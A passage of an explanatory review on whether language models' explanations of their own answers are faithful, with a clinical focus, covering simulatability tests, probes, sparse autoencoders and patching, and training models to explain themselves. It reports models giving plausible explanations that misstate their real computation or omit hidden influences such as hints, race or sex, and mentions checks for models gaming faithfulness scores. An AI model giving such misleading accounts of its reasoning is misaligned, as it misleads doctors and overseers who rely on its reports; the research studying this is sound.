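Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct guesses with and without the explanation. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning that the explanations reduce the number of wrong guesses by 30%. An improvement from 90% to 93% also gives a gain of 0.30, because it removes the same share of a smaller number of errors. A gain of 1 means that every guess is correct with the explanations, and a negative gain means that the explanations make the guesses worse.

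Taking the second patient from real records avoids patients who could not exist. Mayne and colleagues applied the method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records, changing one concept at a time. Changing only the age of a woman in her sixties produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

The test builds on earlier work. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a model's output on edited inputs, and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them predict. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied prose explanations and corrected for those that give away the answer. For example, anyone who reads "the shadowing indicates pneumonia" can predict the output "pneumonia" without learning anything about the model.

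Such leaks are less useful when readers must guess the model's answer to a new case. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models' explanations led readers to correct guesses about new cases. They scored only the guesses made with the explanation, whereas Mayne and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, subtract the score for guesses made without it. The subtraction matters because predictors can often guess correctly without an explanation.

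### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three are medical datasets on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence, and the other four cover staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The team averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions of the model's other answers, with gains between 11% and 37%. The table gives the gains for five of the models.

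| Reference model | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

This is evidence that the explanations carry information about the models' behaviour, but the predictors still got nearly one case in five wrong after reading GPT-5.2's explanations. Some of those errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every case would have scored only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

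Of the seven datasets, diabetes had the highest average gain (42.8%) and the moral dilemmas had the lowest (6.0%), with heart disease and breast cancer recurrence in between. In a side experiment on the heart disease, breast cancer recurrence and income datasets, Qwen 3 32B scored between 26% and 30% under three different wordings of the prompt. The averages include some failures. For the small model Qwen 3 1.7B, explanations about breast cancer recurrence gave no clear benefit.

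Two of the printed cases suggest why some explanations help more than others. In the first, a man in his forties has chest pain that is not typical of heart disease, and the reference model answers no. Its explanation lists his normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol among the most important factors. The man he is paired with has high blood pressure and borderline cholesterol. A reader can tell that both differences make a "no" less likely, but not whether they are enough to change the answer.

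The diabetes case is easier. The model answers no for a woman with prediabetic glucose, and its explanation includes the fact that such levels are by definition below the range for diabetes. The second woman has the same glucose level but lower insulin and a lower genetic risk, so a reader can be fairly confident of another no. Clear cut-offs like this may have helped raise the diabetes score, though Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in too many ways for firm conclusions.

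However, the models were correct on only about 48% to 61% of the heart disease cases. The task may have been unusually hard, because the team rounded measurements into broad categories and chose groups of similar patients with different outcomes. Even so, a doctor could learn from an explanation exactly how a model would judge her next patient, and that judgement could be little better than chance.

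The models' stated confidence was misleading in a similar way. Explanations given with high confidence improved the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for those given with low confidence. But the high-confidence answers were correct 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the low-confidence answers, which were rare.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

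An explanation might help a predictor without containing anything specific to the reference model. For example, a sensible paragraph about heart disease could draw the predictor's attention to the entries that most models would weigh. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

Self-explanations were more useful than outside explanations in all five families, even when the outside explanation came from a stronger model. The gain for the GPT-5 family was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. The advantage of self-explanations was larger than average on breast cancer recurrence (4.6 points) and heart disease (4.0 points).

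A model's explanation of its own answer can help predict its other answers, as a case from the staff turnover data shows. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. A second employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's second prediction correctly when they had that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

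Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage of self-explanations seems real but small. Outside explanations, whose writers had no access to the reference model's workings, produced between 88% and 95% of the gain that self-explanations did. Most of the gain is therefore weak evidence that a model reported its own reasons.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern for three small models answering reading-comprehension questions. Llama 3's chain-of-thought raised a predictor's accuracy at guessing Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and at guessing the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth infer that most of the benefit came from information about the task.

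Even the remaining advantage may not come from a model observing its own calculations. A model that learned from its training text to treat age as important in heart disease will probably weigh age heavily in its answers and mention it often in its explanations. Its explanations would then fit its answers better than another model's would, even if it had no record of how it reached a particular answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that the advantage also appears in Gemma 3, which writes no hidden reasoning it could copy from. Copying therefore can't fully explain the advantage, but learned associations that affect both answers and explanations still could.

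### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of each model's explanations were highly misleading, including 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the predictors may have been wrong before reading the explanation too, since the definition doesn't depend on their earlier guesses.

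In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight ahead, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it preferred not to swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the four men. The stated principle was respectable, and a reader of the first answer had no reason to suspect that the model would not follow it in the next case.

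The medical data has a less dramatic version of the problem. In the breast cancer pairs, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as likely when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy as when both or neither had. Tumour grade influenced the models' answers more than any other entry, but a difference in grade brought no such increase. The explanations apparently conveyed the role of tumour grade better than that of radiotherapy. A hospital could use this kind of breakdown to learn which parts of an explanation its staff should trust least, but it would have to repeat the test on its own model and patients.

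### When people do the predicting

The predictors in this study were language models, and their own biases affected the score. When the reference model gave both patients the same answer, the predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. So part of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to overestimate the effect of small differences. Telling them in every case that the model seldom changes its answer might have achieved some of this. The two strongest predictors also gained only about 5 points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A doctor who already has a good sense of how a model behaves might gain even less.

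People have benefited much less in the one direct comparison. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. When the volunteers could read GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One would expect this pattern if the explanations were more plausible than informative.

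The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. A persuasive detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess. A language model given the same task matched the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them. The study was small and did not involve medicine, but its results make it risky to assume that doctors would gain as much as the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study.

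Doctors have done part of this task with a readable model. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) studied an additive model that estimates intensive-care patients' risk of dying in hospital. They showed eight of its risk curves to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The doctors judged whether statements about the curves were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 a minute carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and typically felt certain that they understood the curves. Complicated curves were harder to read, and the doctors disagreed about which curves contradicted medical knowledge.

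This is encouraging for additive models, but the doctors read the model itself, one or two inputs at a time. They did not have to predict its overall answer for a patient or work from prose that might be false. *TalkToModel* (2022) presents a system that answers typed questions about a prediction model, and reports that users, including healthcare workers, understood such models better through conversation than with existing tools. Using that system is also different from relying on a language model's account of itself.

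The format of the answers also matters. All the main results of Mayne and colleagues come from choices between two options, and the medical cases are short lists of entries. A doctor who asks for a treatment plan gets several paragraphs, and no explanation could let her predict the exact wording for another patient. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether an explanation narrows down the possible outputs, for instance to summaries that mention a certain event. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not help predictors.

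### Why ablation and hint tests give worse results

The gains conflict less than they seem to with the low scores from ablation and the many hints that models fail to acknowledge. A gain of 35% still leaves 65% of the predictors' errors in place. The tests also measure different things, so the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

The model that diagnoses pancreatitis from any two of three findings gave an explanation that scored zero on ablation for the patient who had all three. That score is misleading if the explanation states that any two findings are enough. A reader could then predict the model's answer for every combination of the three, so the explanation would earn a perfect simulatability score.

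This kind of test is less good at revealing the influence of hints. In the case of the man with the letter, the symptoms cited in the explanation might predict the model's answers very well for patients whose letters contain no suggested diagnosis. If the test set includes only such patients, the explanation will score well and the test won't reveal the letter's influence. The datasets that Mayne and colleagues used contain no letters or notes from earlier software, and the predictor can see which one or two entries differ. A doctor reading a full record has hundreds of possible influences to consider.

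Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less useful because newer models increasingly resist hints. The "always B" pattern did fail to sway the commercial models, but the same models usually followed a plainly stated wrong answer. As long as hints of that kind still work, a hospital has reason to run both kinds of test. Mayne and colleagues themselves warn that an average score may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

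A high score would also not show how a model reached its answer. Suppose that, according to its explanations, a model flags possible heart disease in men over 55 who have chest pain on exertion. This rule might match nearly all its answers even if the model never applied it and instead responded to each description's overall resemblance to cases in its training text. The difference would hardly matter for typical patients, but it would matter for a 70-year-old man with chest pain on exertion whose referral is unusually worded. The model may fail to flag heart disease in his case, even though the rule predicts that it will.

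## Using a model's internals to check its explanations and train better ones

A tester who can change only the case has to guess which influences to try. If she never thinks to delete the last line of the family doctor's letter, she won't discover that it decided the man's diagnosis. Someone with access to the model's internals can look for a trace of the letter in the activations, the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. A hospital can record these numbers for an open-weight model it runs on its own computers, but not for Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose developers keep them private.

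### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from a model's activations. Researchers would build one for the letter by running several thousand referrals through the model, half of them with a suggested diagnosis, and training the probe to tell the two halves apart from the activations alone. If the probe works on new referrals, the activations carry information about the suggestion, but the model may not use it when it answers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes being able to decode a concept from knowing how the output would change if the concept did.

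A probe also finds only what its builders look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a$ is the activations at one point in the model, $f$ is the list of features and $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt version of $a$. The $W$ and $b$ terms are learned in training, and $\sigma$ sets all but the strongest features to zero. Training brings $\hat{a}$ as close to $a$ as possible. Ideally, each feature has one meaning after training.

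The extra length helps because a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers. Suppose two numbers represent three concepts, with fever as (1, 0), cough as (0, 1) and pregnancy as (0.7, 0.7). The activations (2.1, 2.1) could mean fever and cough together, or pregnancy alone. A sparse autoencoder tends to output pregnancy because that takes one active feature instead of two. This is usually reasonable, since most concepts are absent from most texts, but it is wrong if the patient just has a fever and a cough.

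The features come without names, so researchers usually have a language model read passages that strongly activate a feature and write a label for it. They then score the label by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new passages.

Patching tests whether the model uses what the researchers have found. They would run the man's case once with the last line of the letter and once with a neutral line of the same length. Then they would repeat the second run, but overwrite some of its activations with those from the first. Suppose the probability of "pulmonary embolism" is 70% with the line, 20% without it and 60% in the patched run. The copied activations have restored

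$$\frac{60-20}{70-20} = 0.8$$

of the line's effect, so they carry most of it. Researchers can also set a single feature to zero, or strengthen it, which they call steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes patching as the gold standard for finding causes inside a model, but an expensive one, because there are so many places to patch.

### How a model added 36 and 59

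Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) used features and interventions to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 plus 59, the sum it had explained wrongly. The model used two paths at once. One produced a rough estimate, in which features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other determined only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

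When the team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, but the features that produced the 95 were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to do sums and learned to explain them through different processes.

An intervention showed that the last-digit feature affects the model's answers. The same feature was active when the model predicted 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When the team replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

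The model's account of carrying the 1 would do very well on a simulatability test, since it predicts the answer to every sum that the model gets right. Deleting or changing digits would not easily reveal that the account is false. Researchers had to examine the model's activations to show that.

### Textbook cases with an unnamed diagnosis

The team also tried simple medical cases. One described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. The pregnancy activated these features most strongly, followed by the blood pressure. When the team suppressed them, the model's most likely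 answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis the model had represented.

Here the written explanation was consistent with the model's internals. The model wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, and the intervention confirmed that the model's representation of preeclampsia had influenced the answer.

In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain and gave several numbered reasons, including that chest pain could indicate a heart attack. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, contributed to that answer, but they received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model chose the question based on how well it would separate the possible diagnoses,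 though a doctor reading the numbered reasons would probably assume that it had.

They caution that these were easy cases, that their diagrams show only part of the computation, and that such tools don't justify trusting medical answers without human experts. In experiments on whether the model recognises a person's name, they had to raise features far above their usual levels to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

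### Gender and race in clinical notes

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the internals of biomedical models as underexplored. Two of the more detailed studies concern patients' gender and race.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied patching to the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). When they asked the model to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94% of the time, although women make up about 76% of real American patients. The team then took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into one middle layer, at the name of the disease. The copied activations had little effect at their original strength, but at double strength or more, every invented patient was male. Race was harder to change because information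 about it was spread over more layers.

The team then tested whether such changes affected clinical judgements. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" activations than with the "male" ones, and 8.25 points more often with the "Black" activations than with the "white" ones. These differences varied considerably with the wording of the question. In one published reply, produced with the "Black" activations, the model attributed the patient's risk to her anxiety and her interest in alternative medicine.

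In one test, the correct diagnosis moved an average of 0.24 places in the model's ranked list between male and female, and 0.08 places between Black and white. Each figure comes from a single case. The patches show that gender and race can influence the model's judgement, though the effects were mostly small. They don't show what decided the answer for any real patient.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They ran discharge summaries through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions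 of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Next they strengthened this feature while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

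The prompt required the models to state the patient's race before answering, but a keyword search found no mention of race in any of the reasoning. In the printed example, the smaller model answers no before steering. After steering, it describes the patient as African American, answers yes, and cites stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The researchers had introduced the cause themselves, so this example shows more directly than most that an explanation left one out. But the result doesn't show how often race affects the models' answers when nobody has altered their activations.

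The feature mattered much less in realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace wrote a race into each patient's notes and asked the model, for example, whether the notes suggested cocaine abuse or whether a patient in pain should get medication. In all five comparisons, the model's preference between yes and no differed somewhat for Black and white patients. Setting the race features to zero changed that preference by at most 2.9%. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons and over-corrected in the cocaine comparison.

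Removing the feature had worked much better when the smaller model only had to invent patients who abused cocaine. The share of Black patients fell from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when the team told the model to avoid stereotypes. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in real notes. If so, an auditor can't rule out that race influenced a recommendation just because removing the race feature didn't change it.

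### Features in X-ray models

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The sparse autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, with about 256 active at a time, and GPT-4o wrote labels for the features. Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels that scored above 0.75 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. Another 7,500 (46%) had labels that scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

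One of the best labels, with a score of 0.96, was for the placement or removal of chest tubes. An auditor who worries that a model detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung would want such a feature. However, GPT-4o saw only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because the team doubted it could read the images. The label therefore describes the reports for X-rays in which the feature was active, and the feature may respond to something else in the images.

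Steering gave mixed results on 7,906 X-ray studies. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no others. In about 35% of cases nothing changed, and unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. When the team strengthened a feature labelled as immediate notification by telephone, one report gained mentions of a collapsed lung and a second collection of fluid. Changing a feature can clearly change a report, but an unrelated change like this one does not support the feature's label.

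*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) describes a system that finds the features that are active for an X-ray and has a language model write the report from their labels. This resembles a concept bottleneck, except that a language model names the concepts after training, so any wrong label goes into the report. *MedSAE* (2025), which used MedGemma to name features of chest X-rays, says that medical experts still need to validate such features. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines MedGemma's own features to find out why the model's answers flip when someone rewords the question.

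Newer studies disagree about how useful features are in practice. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which includes tests on clinical triage, concludes that these methods cannot correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports features in open-weight models that are active only on matching clinical narratives and that drive the models' behaviour, including on open-ended questions. Both could be right, since it is easier to change a model's answers than to change the wrong answers without also changing correct ones.

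### Wrong labels

A feature label is itself an explanation, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Ahsan and Wallace found a Gemma feature with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that, in hospital notes, was active on heart valve replacements. Another feature, labeled as being about highway development, was active on words such as "bypass" and turned out to concern blood flow and access to blood vessels. The team had a language model write new labels from clinical text.

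These mistakes were easy to notice because road building is an unlikely topic for a discharge summary. A plausible label, such as "heart valve replacement", would go unnoticed even if the feature also responded to old age. To check it, a doctor would have to compare passages where the feature was active with passages where it wasn't, then do the same for hundreds of other features. No doctor can do this unaided during a shift, so doctors would depend on someone else's summary of the model's internals.

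### Training a model to describe its own computations

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li suggests that the model itself could provide the summary. In her example, a model diagnoses acid reflux and the user asks what caused that prediction. If the user's suggestion influenced the model, its answer should disclose that. Current models don't do this reliably, so researchers have begun training them to.

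In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers to train a model's explanations. They ran an experiment on a model, wrote the result as a sentence, and trained a copy of the model to produce that sentence when asked about the experiment. The original stayed fixed, so strictly speaking the copy learned to explain the original rather than itself.

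The researchers first trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe features. They inserted a feature into the prompt in place of a word and asked the copy what the feature encoded. For a feature active on Tokyo, NYC and Paris, the correct answer might be "city names". They scored each description by using it to predict where the feature would be active, then correlating those predictions with the feature's actual activity. On features left out of training, the copy's descriptions scored 0.45, compared with 0.36 for Llama without this training and 0.41 for Qwen3-8B trained on the same features.

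The published labels that served as correct answers scored only 0.43. The team also examined 100 of the copy's descriptions that a separate judge had scored zero, and attributed only 27 to real failures by the copy. Most of the other zeros came from faulty labels, inconsistent judging or features that were too rarely active to describe well. It is encouraging that a model can do better than the labels it learned from, but such poor labels also make progress hard to measure.

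In another task, the copy had to predict whether patching would change the original model's answer, and to what. For example, the original model might complete "Paris is the capital of" with some activations copied from "Rome is the capital of". Qwen trained on its own results was completely right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama trained on Qwen's results and 5% for untrained Qwen. But a version of Qwen trained without seeing the copied activations scored 60%, so most of this success evidently came from learning what such patches usually do.

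The remaining task is the closest to what a doctor needs. The model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and must say whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be.

| Model explained | Model giving the explanation | Completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen, untrained | 30.2% |
| Qwen | Qwen, trained | 62.7% |
| Qwen | Llama, trained | 14.6% |
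| Llama | Llama, untrained | 21.0% |
| Llama | Llama, trained | 18.2% |
| Llama | Qwen, trained | 33.1% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases, although the team had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers depended on the hint. Training doubled Qwen's score but did not improve Llama's. Each trained model explained itself better than it explained the other, which Li and colleagues see as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. However, a hospital would have got a better explanation of Llama's answers from Qwen than from Llama.

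### Explanations that keep up with the model

When a model learns to explain itself, its answers may change too, and the explanations it is learning from can go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem with Qwen3-8B. They recorded how removing a cue changed the model's answers, then trained the model to report those changes while penalising it for drifting from its original answers:

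$$\text{loss} = \text{error in explanations} + \lambda \times \text{drift in answers}$$

The model's answers still changed somewhat during training. Suppose the original model answered "pulmonary embolism" with the last line of the letter and "pneumonia" without it, but the trained model answers "pneumonia" both times. The training material would still train the model to say that removing the line changes its answer, which is no longer true.

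When old and current behaviour differed in this way, the model's explanations usually matched its current behaviour. They did so in 79% of these cases for general-knowledge questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the answers drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

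The team also copied activations between prompts, a method called patching. This shifted the model's answer and its explanation in largely the same places, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. The trained explanation therefore seems to draw on the same computation as the answer, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its sum.

It is less clear when this coupling appears. In one experiment, the training explanations had to agree with the model's current behaviour about 70% of the time, and at 60% the effect collapsed. Yet the coupling survived when all the explanations came from Llama, even though the same explanation fit both Llama's and Qwen's behaviour on only 53% of questions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues also report an experiment with different learning rates, which suggests that agreement does not fully explain the coupling.

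In their most practical result, they trained a model to answer nonsense questions while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions, although it had never seen an explanation of one. A hospital whose supplier keeps updating its model would want explanations that adapt to new behaviour in this way. But each model in the study dealt with only one kind of cue, so the result may not extend to a full patient record.

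### Rewards, adapters and causes beyond hints

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a method that rewards models directly for scoring well on a faithfulness test. The researchers inserted random words or a user's opinion into questions and rewarded explanations for disclosing the insertions that affected the answer. The scores of two small models, Llama and Qwen, rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on a correlation scale, and reached 0.691 on question sets left out of training. Training on one type of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. Llama improved somewhat on opinions after training on random words, but did not improve on random words after training on opinions, and Qwen did not improve in either case.

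Another approach takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* presents an adapter, a small add-on with only a few thousand numbers, that feeds an activation pattern back into the model in place of a word. The model then generates a description of the pattern. The adapter makes these descriptions more reliable, whereas without it they are sometimes plausible but made up. They often reveal an intermediate fact that the model inferred but left out of its output. For the pregnant woman, that fact might be preeclampsia.

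A real patient's record contains no planted hint, and anything in it could cause a bad answer. The 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* searched for causes instead of planting them. An AI agent looked for surprising behaviour in a model's replies to real users, then edited the prompts until it found what caused the behaviour. One model kept misreading a short piece of code because of misleading variable names, and the error nearly disappeared when the agent renamed the variables.

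The researchers trained models on thousands of these investigations. Models trained to answer whether a particular edit would change their behaviour improved in every setting, including on hints, which the training had not covered. Those trained to write open-ended explanations improved much less. On hints, only the larger of the two models made notable progress, from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Its explanations helped weak predictors guess its behaviour but made strong predictors worse at it.

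This result is disappointing for doctors, who are more likely to ask why the model suggested a clot than whether deleting line 14 would change its answer. The study also found no privileged access, since Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen itself did. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

Explanations may become more faithful without special training. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* compares three models, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama, on MedQA and on questions about social bias. The wording of the instructions and the number and quality of worked examples in the prompt significantly affected how faithful the explanations were. Instruction tuning, the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved measured faithfulness on MedQA. A hospital can control the prompt, but it should repeat any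 faithfulness test whenever it or its supplier changes the wording.

### Whether training on a test only teaches the test

One objection to all these methods is that a model trained to pass a faithfulness test may learn little beyond how to pass it. For example, it might learn to mention any phrase that looks like a hint without changing its other explanations. The weak transfer between random words and opinions is consistent with this, as is the modest progress on open-ended explanations.

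There is good reason to think that the models learned more than a form of words. The reward method's developers looked for signs that their models were gaming the score and report ruling this out. Guo and colleagues never trained their model to explain its drifted answers, yet its explanations followed them. The patching results also came from a test not used in training. These findings are weaker evidence about other kinds of causes, such as an old diagnosis in the patient's record.

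The correct answers in these studies came mainly from experiments on models, so an explanation could not succeed just by sounding good. Commercial models, however, also learn from people's preferences, and that training could reward explanations for pleasing people rather than for being accurate. Guo and colleagues added other training material, including warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more inclined to agree with users, and found that explanations still matched the model as it changed. They did not test the effect of having raters reward the explanations themselves.

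Belinda Li hopes that training can also change a model's behavior to match its explanations, so that a model trained to say it ignores users' suggestions starts to ignore them. This would be better for the man with the letter, provided that someone compared his diagnosis with and without the last line instead of relying on the model's explanation.

Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did their explanation training on general-knowledge questions, facts about the world, moral judgements and refusals, not on patients' records. The MedQA comparison is closer to medicine, but it concerns prompting and ordinary tuning, and exam questions are much tidier than a hospital file. The hint-removal task would be fairly easy to test in a clinical setting. A hospital with an open-weight model could run old referrals through it with and without the family doctor's suggestion, and train the model to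 report the difference. It could then test the model on influences left out of the training, such as a diagnosis that earlier software had entered in the record.

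## Links to sources and to the patient's record

A doctor can look for a blood clot in a patient without knowing how a model reached its diagnosis. Statements she can check, each linked to the blood result, scan or guideline behind it, help her more. Many medical systems now attach such links, which provide evidence about the patient or the treatment but don't explain how the model reached its answer.

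### The argument for checkable explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. In one of its examples, an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out. If it answers only "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, she can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall, without knowing how the AI found it.

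Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known, and the five successes came from mazes and question-answering tasks, which are very different from clinical work.

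They conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations help auditors and may expose a fatal flaw, such as a highlight outside the lung in a lung cancer scan. They expect this to happen rarely, because a model's wrong answers often rest on credible reasons. A doctor who rejects an answer because of such a flaw still has to make the diagnosis herself.

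One objection is that a system can show only the checkable facts that support its answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible.

Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A correct route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so a person checking the answer would need to see all three routes. Choosing a treatment is more like this maze than the first one. A system might cite only true sentences about the benefits of one drug and leave out a better drug. They mention systems that present evidence for and against several options without recommending any. That would make the choice fairer, although the system would still select the options and the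 evidence.

### How a system attaches a source

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant text and gives it to a language model along with the question. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a common set-up. Developers split guidelines or papers into short passages, and a program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. The language model then writes an answer and cites a passage for each statement.

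Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such links are unfaithful by design. Readers can't tell from the citation number whether the system used the source to write the answer or found it afterwards.

The remaining step is to test whether the passage supports the statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to attach word-for-word quotes so that a clinician could check a statement without opening another document. In their test, a program checked that each statement had a quote and that the quote appeared in the source. A language model then judged whether the quote supported every part of the statement. In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from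 12 weeks to prevent preeclampsia. The quote covered the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks.

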